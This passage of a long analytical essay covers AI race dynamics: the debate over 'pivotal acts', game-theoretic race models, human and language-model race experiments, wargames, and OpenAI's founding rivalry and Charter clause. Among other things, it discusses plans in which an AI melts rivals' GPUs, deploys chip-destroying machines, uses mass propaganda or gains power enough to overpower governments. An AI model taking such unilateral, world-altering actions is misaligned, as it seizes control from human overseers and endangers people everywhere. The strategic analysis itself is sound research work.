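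Wentworth's best evidence was gain-of-function research. The world still had not banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of what it could do. He asked how a demonstration by an AI company would lead governments to do better. He admitted the comparison is imperfect, but thought the differences helped his case, because everyone understands why plagues are frightening and no enormous industry depends on making viruses more dangerous.

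Several people later tried to answer him. One argued that the lack of a precise model proves little, because very intelligent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, had reasoned carefully about nuclear weapons and still got the politics wrong. Another suggested that governments may see AI as a threat to themselves. Covid-19 was terrible for people but most states survived it, whereas a demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government might get every government's attention. A third pointed to the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which were costly and had no equivalent for gain-of-function research. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was not satisfied. He wanted an explanation of why governments would respond well to AGI that also explained why they were funding gain-of-function research.

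Critch's process requires only some governments to respond well at first, but a lasting halt would require nearly all of them to do so. One case of failed regulation is therefore weak evidence against the early steps, though stronger evidence against the whole process. Critics of Wentworth's argument also asked for more cases, including ones where governments had reduced a risk, but nobody in the discussion worked out how often governments succeed.

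### Keeping the option open

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but did not want to rule out pivotal acts. He would search all the options and choose a process if it turned out to be best. One process he liked was running thousands of fast emulations of the best human thinkers, who could watch AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. A reader doubted that this could be done in time, because emulating people probably requires experiments on human brains that early advanced AI would not have.

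Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer". A plan can be less likely to *cause* a disaster, or less likely to be *followed* by one. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration restricted testing, which reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but he argued that the lack of tests did far more harm. Likewise, a careful AI project that waits for many partners is less likely to destroy the world itself, but a careless rival might do so in the meantime. Bensinger favoured slowing AI progress overall. He feared unnecessary delays only for a careful project that was already building its AGI and had little time left. He also worried that a plan with many participants and steps is harder to check for flaws.

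Above all, Bensinger did not want people to treat the subject as taboo. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it in advance. A critic saw a 2% to 5% chance that the solution would be an act planned as a pivotal act. Even that chance would justify some research, but it matters who does it. A leading AI company that compared possible acts would give its rivals the fears that Critch describes, while an academic doing the same would not.

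The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a compromise. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act is probably a bad idea, but thought that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to carry one out should perhaps do so. A team in that position could infer that AI had advanced very quickly, that others were probably close behind, and that regulation had failed to stop at least one project from getting this far. Alexander did not think that a norm of acting in this situation would speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will ignore norms anyway, and well-meaning teams should be equally happy for any other well-meaning team to succeed.

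He recognised that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned, but he left that risk to ordinary cost-benefit calculation and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased. The unilateralist's curse is one, since the first team to act may be the one that most overestimates its own AI's safety. The norm also requires teams to recognise each other as well-meaning, which competing companies rarely do.

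### The day after

Supporters of a pivotal act also have to explain what happens afterward. One commenter on Critch's first post imagined a team that had just melted the world's GPUs. Every government would consider the team an enemy and could rebuild the chip factories, in a more hostile world than before. To prevent this, the team's AI would have to be capable of defeating every country's armed forces, and the team would have to become a government or control the existing ones. An AI that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned one, even though the appeal of a pivotal act is that it is supposed to require less than full alignment.

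A defender agreed that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal unless something stopped people from making new ones. The defender suggested AI-generated propaganda, or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs and are very hard to get rid of, but only to show that other kinds of option existed. The objector thought propaganda on this scale was just another way of governing the world, and that people would design chips the machines did not recognise.

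Yudkowsky has conceded much of this. When a reader asked whether he expected a major government to back the team, he answered that he did not know how to solve the political problem, though it looked much less impossible than alignment. He could not see any current owner of a large AI laboratory, or its government, knowingly going along with a pivotal act. The closest he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader feared that a larger country would seize the AI and the team. Someone else remarked that Singapore would be less tempting to threaten if its ally could find and melt any object it liked, which is the kind of military power the first objector had said the team would need.

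Another commenter, who had worked on hardware, doubted that anyone could prepare such an act quickly or in secret. The commenter estimated that working out a solution takes less than 1% of the effort in an engineering project, and the rest goes into building, testing and fixing it. Even standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took a year during the chip shortage. The commenter also cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed only about a tenth of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it targeted, even though its makers knew exactly which machines they were attacking. A pivotal act has to reach nearly every rival. If this is right, a hostile AI would face the same delays, which would make both the act and the sudden catastrophe it is meant to prevent less likely and give other institutions more time to respond.

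### Different speeds, different plans

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thinks the critics often avoid the hardest case. Critch and Christiano tend to assume gradual progress with many strong competitors, while MIRI meant its plans for a world in which one project suddenly pulls far ahead. Kosoy asks what a cooperative developer should do in that world if it can build an aligned AI alone but cannot persuade countries to build one together.

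Kosoy's main answer is that the developer should promise never to make anyone predictably regret having supported the project, or having failed to oppose it. It should also obey international law, except where breaking it is absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. It should compensate economies it disrupts, and use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions. Kosoy acknowledges that this demands more of the AI than a narrow pivotal task does, because the AI has to find plans that fit all the promises. One reader feared plans that would help slightly if progress was sudden but do enormous damage if it was not. Kosoy replied that the developer needs to be certain only that its AI is aligned. Rivals would still have to believe the promises, or the project would frighten them as much as any other.

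In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better than a small group acting alone. Since none existed, he thought that whoever was in a position to prevent a catastrophe would have to do it. He said they should end the danger without imposing their own vision of a good future, and leave that choice to humanity as a whole. This is a useful limit on the purpose of a pivotal act. But a group that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI has to keep its power for as long as the danger lasts, and nobody else could force it to respect the limit.

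### What outsiders have done since

The United States has partly met Wentworth's challenge on gain-of-function research. In May 2024, after years of dispute among scientists and officials, the government published a framework to balance the benefits of the research against its risks. Agencies were still putting it into effect when Donald Trump won the presidency again. The New Atlantis reported in *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* that he and his advisers were poised to ban the research. His executive order of May 2025 concerns research that "could cause significant societal consequences", a phrase that the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Biosomething*, treats as the point of the whole order.

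The order mainly cut off or suspended federal funding in one country, which is far from the worldwide ban Yudkowsky and Wentworth had in mind. It also came after a pandemic that killed millions and an election that brought critics of the research to power. The episode supports Critch's view that outsiders can act, but it offers less support for his method of showing evidence to neutral experts, because politicians replaced the experts' own compromise when it had hardly begun.

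The chip restrictions show that a government will also accept large costs to control AI. But they were meant to hold back China, and a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival may be reluctant to restrain its own companies.

AI demonstrations have become much more impressive since 2022, and by late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slower pace. But those executives are insiders, and as of December 2026 no international agreement limits how powerful an AI a company may train. The same companies had been racing for years, although none had announced a plan to shut down the others by force. A race can evidently start without such a plan, though Critch may be right that one would make it worse.

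## A mathematical race model: when entering a race adds risk

A race can become dangerous even when no developer plans to attack its rivals and all of them fear a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a short mathematical model that later researchers have extended and criticised. The model helps explain why critics think a new competitor adds risk. With a small addition, it also shows what would have to be true for a careful newcomer to reduce the risk instead.

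### How teams trade safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

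A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival, which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, as each cuts its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

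### Two teams and a known lead

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Undercutting therefore pays if

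*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can thus afford a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could undercut it and win a payoff of just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. If the leader chooses 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut.

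A lead that allows complete safety between fairly friendly teams can still leave disaster likely between bitter enemies. A leader can therefore make the race safer without increasing its lead by giving rivals less reason to fear its victory, for instance by promising to share the benefits. A leader that planned to shut its rivals down by force would give them more reason to fear its victory, which supports Critch's worry about such plans.

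The model measures leads in units of safety. A lead of 1 would let a team that took every precaution tie with one that took none. Nobody knows how many months that is, so the formula cannot convert a lead measured in months into a probability of disaster.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2:

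| Race | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and more teams usually don't either. When no capabilities are known, each team in a race of five expects a one-in-five chance of winning. Cutting its own safety does harm only if it wins, so it has less to lose from doing so than a team with one rival. When all capabilities are known, extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

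As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising finding that information about capability adds danger. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts back sharply on safety. Knowing everyone's capability is usually worse than knowing only one's own, though it can be better when *μ* and enmity are both low.

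This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), models races in which luck also affects who wins. When a small lead brings only a slightly better chance of winning, teams gain less by cutting corners, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Public knowledge of capabilities then often makes the race safer. Including luck seems closer to real AI development, where progress depends partly on which research ideas happen to work.

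The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This raises the risk, because the losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

### The newcomer's decision

All teams in the original model have the same attitude to risk, so the model cannot show whether an unusually careful team should join the race. The numbers in the following calculation are invented for illustration.

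Suppose that the existing developers would cause a disaster with probability *R*. A newcomer would win the race with probability *q*, and its own AI would cause a disaster with probability *r*. Its entry also changes the overall risk by an amount *d*, mainly because rivals hurry. The total risk after entry is

*qr* + (1 − *q*)*R* + *d*,

which is lower than *R* only if *q*(*R* − *r*) is greater than *d*.

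With *q* = 25%, *R* = 20% and *r* = 10%, the risk falls to 17.5% before counting *d*, so the newcomer can add at most 2.5 percentage points before its entry raises the overall risk. This margin is small, even though the newcomer is twice as safe as its rivals, because somebody else still wins three times out of four. The newcomer could improve its chance of winning by moving faster, but that would probably make its own AI less safe and alarm its rivals more.

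A good influence on rivals makes *d* negative. Suppose rivals copy the newcomer's safety methods, which cuts the risk from their AI from 20% to 16%. If the newcomer's entry has no other effect, rivals still win 75% of the time, so *d* is −3 points and the total risk is 14.5%. Entry would then reduce the risk even if the newcomer's AI were no safer than its rivals' AI was before. A company that joins a race to make it safer may therefore do more good by influencing its rivals than by winning, but only if they copy its methods and would not have adopted them anyway.

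An overconfident newcomer can raise the total risk while expecting to lower it. Suppose its entry adds 2 percentage points, and it believes its own risk is 10% when it is really 18%. It expects to lower the total risk from 20% to 19.5%, but actually raises it to 21.5%. Founders who think too poorly of their competitors make the same mistake by overestimating *R*. The unilateralist's curse makes such errors more likely among those who enter.

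Founders who judge their own companies accurately can still increase risk collectively. Suppose there are three existing developers, all companies have an equal chance of winning, and each careful newcomer adds 2 points of risk. The first newcomer produces a net reduction in total risk of 0.5 points, and the second cancels that reduction. With four newcomers, total risk is about 2.3 points higher than with none. Each founder therefore has to consider how many others are reasoning the same way.

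### How rivals respond

The amount *d* is the hardest to estimate. Two economic models from 2026 suggest that it is usually positive but can be negative.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win.

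Extra money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the same cutoff. It can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because they spend some of it on safety, but it increases the risk when there are too many.

Competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect. This is the best theoretical support for a careful newcomer, but rivals have to believe the commitment. A private company that needs to sell competitive products may find it harder to convince them than a public project would.

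Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company's example. He models three laboratories as AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common limit on research, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than findings.

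Two forces drive the race in Gan's model. Each of the three laboratories wants the prize for arriving first, and each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the other two bear the rest. Averaged over two ways of separating these forces, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk, or 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead. Reducing the value of coming first would therefore help a lot but would not be enough.

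Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total danger depends only on how fast they all go. If each additional laboratory adds its own danger, each may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. When one laboratory limits itself, the others slow down only partly, so it achieves much less alone than a rule for everyone would.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead and everyone would bear the full danger of their own research. This is consistent with the finding that information can make a race more dangerous, since learning that a rival is close is different from receiving its methods. In practice, companies release discoveries late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

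### Racing despite shared ruin

Tan's argument that a larger shared catastrophe does not slow a race, mentioned earlier, first appeared in December 2025 in *The Suicide Region*. The paper starts from the theory of "real options" in finance, which treats a firm's choice to invest now or later as similar to a financial option. Waiting is valuable because the firm may learn that the investment is a bad one, so the theory normally predicts that firms will delay a project with a highly uncertain outcome. Tan wanted to explain why the United States and China were speeding up instead.

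In the model, the leader pays a cost *I* to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and otherwise causes ruin that costs each side *C*. The follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*C* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*C*

The leader and the follower face the same expected cost of ruin, (1 − *π*)*C*, so leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*C*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which is the higher threshold when ruin is costly enough. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

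For example, let *I* = 1, *π* = 0.8, *C* = 20 and *S* = 0, so that the winner takes everything. The suicide region covers AGI values from 1.25 to 6.25. If the AGI is worth 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each prefers to lead, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling the cost of ruin raises the upper limit to 11.25 and does not change the lower one.

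So deploying first can be rational, even though a catastrophe would ruin both sides, if the rival is about to deploy anyway, its AI would be no safer, and the loser of the race gets little. But Tan compares deploying now only with letting the rival deploy at the same moment, not with both sides waiting for safer AI. The value of waiting is central to real options theory, but Tan leaves calculating it to later work.

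The case for deploying first is stronger if a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this "benevolent preemption" and finds the reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of safe deployment at 80% for itself and 70% for its rival. Going first then prevents an expected loss of 20 × 0.1 = 2, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing.

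The saviour premium is the newcomer's benefit *q*(*R* − *r*), multiplied by the cost of ruin, for a developer that is certain to win and adds no danger by trying. It grows with the cost of ruin, so the developers who fear disaster most have the most reason to hurry. If both sides think they are the safer one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong. A limited disaster that convinced each side of the danger, without changing its opinion of the other, could therefore accelerate the race.

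Tan's remedies would have to be large. In the original example, with equally safe developers, the loser would need about 44% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. If a financial penalty were used instead, the developer would have to put up a deposit of 40, twice the loss that ruin would cause one side. Tan admits that nobody could put up such a deposit for a catastrophe that threatened human survival, but thinks that smaller deposits could discourage unsafe deployment.

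Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how danger affects racing. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, both patterns are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects of the other.

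The models differ on whether slowing down makes anyone safer. In Tan's model, the rival deploys regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses reduces the danger to itself, so it has more reason to pause when the danger is greater. For example, if both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race and by 5% when they keep pace with safety, both do better by keeping pace once racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

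In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. According to Tan, reliable monitoring can calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but a side that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring therefore seems more useful early on, or alongside an agreement to share the prize.

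### What the models leave out

Several of these models end when somebody builds the first AGI. If the race continues after that, a careful newcomer's victory is worth less than *q*(*R* − *r*), because the newcomer's care reduces only the risk from its own AGI. To get the full benefit, the winner would also have to stop its rivals, persuade them to stop, or give them a way to build safely.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that considers disaster very unlikely may skip precautions even without a rival. The model's trade-off between safety and speed is another simplification, because some safety work makes AI more reliable and therefore easier to sell, in which case competition encourages it.

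Most of the models treat any safe AGI as a success, except that each side prefers to win. They leave out what the owner might do with the AGI, which matters a great deal if the winner gains power over everyone else. They also mostly leave out sabotage, new laws and staff who refuse to take part.

### Races with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize of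 100 units.

Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. For a winner who had always played unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted safer play in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

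Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than 80% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead and had just played safe were less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Being ahead did not reduce unsafe play among players who had just played unsafe. The experiment also did not test shared ruin, because only winners could suffer a setback and it never harmed the other player.

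In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and added races with three to five players. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the patterns differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs. Such simulations are therefore poor evidence of how companies would react to a newcomer.

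Longer games can include the politics that the equations omit. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team devises up to two policies and decides how to invest in AI research, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

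The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams frequently stole each other's AI models or research secrets. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, contrary to the winner-takes-all assumption. When one bloc did pull ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, but players found it hard to trust agreements and often cheated.

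These are the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They completed records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked on AI or were training to, which made their moves better informed but may have led them to expect a race. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that the equations miss, such as an attack by the losing side, than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

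## OpenAI: a rival to Google and a promise to stop competing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a rival to Google. Its founders feared that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind a year earlier, would reach AGI first, and they distrusted the people who would then control AGI. In 2018 OpenAI made a written promise, rare among companies, to stop competing if another careful project came close to AGI before it did.

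### The case against Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman or published by OpenAI.

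Altman briefly made the first-mover argument and dismissed restraint. He promised to support all regulation, but his plan did not depend on any. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. Five people would govern the project and decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that was not obvious.

Musk worried most about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of creating AGI would probably pass 10% within two or three years. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes Demis Hassabis as a major theme of the court documents and quotes a warning that a good future is very unlikely "if someone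 doesn't slow Demis down".

Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". In a statement in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024), he said that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. He was defending his old team, but the emails offer little evidence for the founders' view of Hassabis beyond their own impressions, and if they misjudged him, they also overestimated how much good a rival could do.

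The rivalry started before OpenAI had built anything. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. A pay war does not make AI less safe, but this one shows how quickly an established leader reacts to a newcomer.

Competing with Google took far more money than a nonprofit could raise. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. By December Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. The founders had wanted an alternative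 to a profit-seeking giant, but within four years they needed investors who expected a profit. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay such investors up to a fixed limit.

Whether OpenAI's entry reduced the danger depends on what would have happened without it. One commenter on the archive blames the founders for "dramatically heating up the race" when DeepMind had no real competition. Another suspects that Musk would have found a reason to build AGI himself no matter who was ahead, and adds that people like him seldom seriously consider joining an existing project to improve it. Google would probably have faced a challenger eventually, since Facebook was already bidding for the same researchers. But Musk was badly wrong to write OpenAI off. It did catch up, and so added much more competition than he had expected.

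### Control among the founders

OpenAI's founders feared that one person would control AGI, and they soon came to fear this of each other. Musk wrote in an April 2016 email that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would not be "controlled by any one company or person". In 2017, while the founders were discussing turning OpenAI into a company, he asked for initial control of it. He expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew to as many as sixteen members.

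On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, wrote to Musk objecting that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", but thought it a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough", and the plan for a company collapsed. Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large grant that year, had reportedly disliked the plan too.

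Sutskever and Brockman had noticed a problem for any first-mover strategy. Its supporters should compare a dangerous rival with whoever will control their own project when it wins, but they usually compare the rival with themselves as they are now. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not taken the problem seriously earlier because imagining success seemed "so hubristic".

### The promise to stop and assist

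On 2 April 2018, Altman sent a draft of the OpenAI Charter to Musk, who had already left the board. Musk replied, "Sounds fine." The published Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was worried the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

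Armstrong and colleagues' race model shows why this could work. The leader in their model neglects safety because a close follower would otherwise win by skimping on it. With two teams, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the follower reliably drops out, the leader can choose complete safety and still win, however small its lead. A third team weakens this effect. If that team is 0.3 behind the leader, is equally hostile and has not promised to drop out, the leader can raise its safety only from 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The follower could reduce this risk further by helping the leader extend its lead over the third team.

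OpenAI's promise also applies only when another project is ahead, so it doesn't limit the company's speed while OpenAI leads. It gives the company a reason to stay ahead so that it never has to stop competing. For such promises to end a race regardless of who leads, every serious competitor would need to make one and trust the others to keep theirs.

### Who decides, and who would have to agree

OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, and the wording leaves much open, including how safe is safe enough, whose values count and how anyone could tell that a project has a better-than-even chance. The founders' views in 2017 suggest how OpenAI might apply the conditions. They considered DeepMind the likely leader and feared that it would create a dictatorship, so the most obvious rival would have failed the test of being "value-aligned".

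The promise is also hard to apply when leads are small. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier, the leading companies are presumably even closer to each other. By the time one of them had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, its nearest rivals would have almost as good a chance. Each could sincerely believe that it would finish first and that the others should assist it.

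Investors are another obstacle. When OpenAI set up its profit-making company in 2019, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got "reduced or zero payouts". That year it also negotiated an investment from Microsoft. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger.

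OpenAI could still have stopped competing and lent its researchers to a rival without merging. But Microsoft's veto removed the simplest way to combine two companies' staff, computers and secrets. A rival that knew about the veto would have had less reason to rely on the promise. If the account is right, OpenAI's most important outside investor got a say over the clause little more than a year after OpenAI published it.

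The Charter's promise to stop competing came closest to a test in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then approached Amodei, who had left to co-found Anthropic, about merging the two companies. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The idea did not get very far, according to Palazzolo in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. This was only an indirect test, because the board wanted Amodei as its new chief executive and was not applying the Charter. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They were defending a leader and a company they believed in, and many also held valuable shares. A board that announced that OpenAI would stop competing and help Anthropic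 could expect at least as much resistance.

### Whether the promise still stands

In 2023 OpenAI still presented the clause as a reason to trust it. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause next to the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the company's operating agreement at the time put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

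OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025 but kept the clause. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object on condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, and neither side can end that agreement alone. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or move its headquarters, but changes to the Charter are not listed among those that require notice.

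Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment, but noted that the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI had not put it there. The campaigners asked OpenAI to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. The details matter partly because the new company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests only on questions of safety and security, so they could weigh the losses to shareholders if they treated giving up the race as a business decision.

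*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles that do not include the promise to stop competing. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is looser than the earlier promise because it does not specify a trigger or require OpenAI to help anyone else finish first. He also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain the omission. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor.

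That claim overstates OpenAI's formal position. The Charter, including the clause, was still on its website in late June 2026, and Altman's publication of a new list does not end the conditions set by the two states. The claim is more convincing as a prediction of what OpenAI would do. Insiders said that the Charter no longer guides the company, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman called instead for limits that would apply to every leading laboratory.

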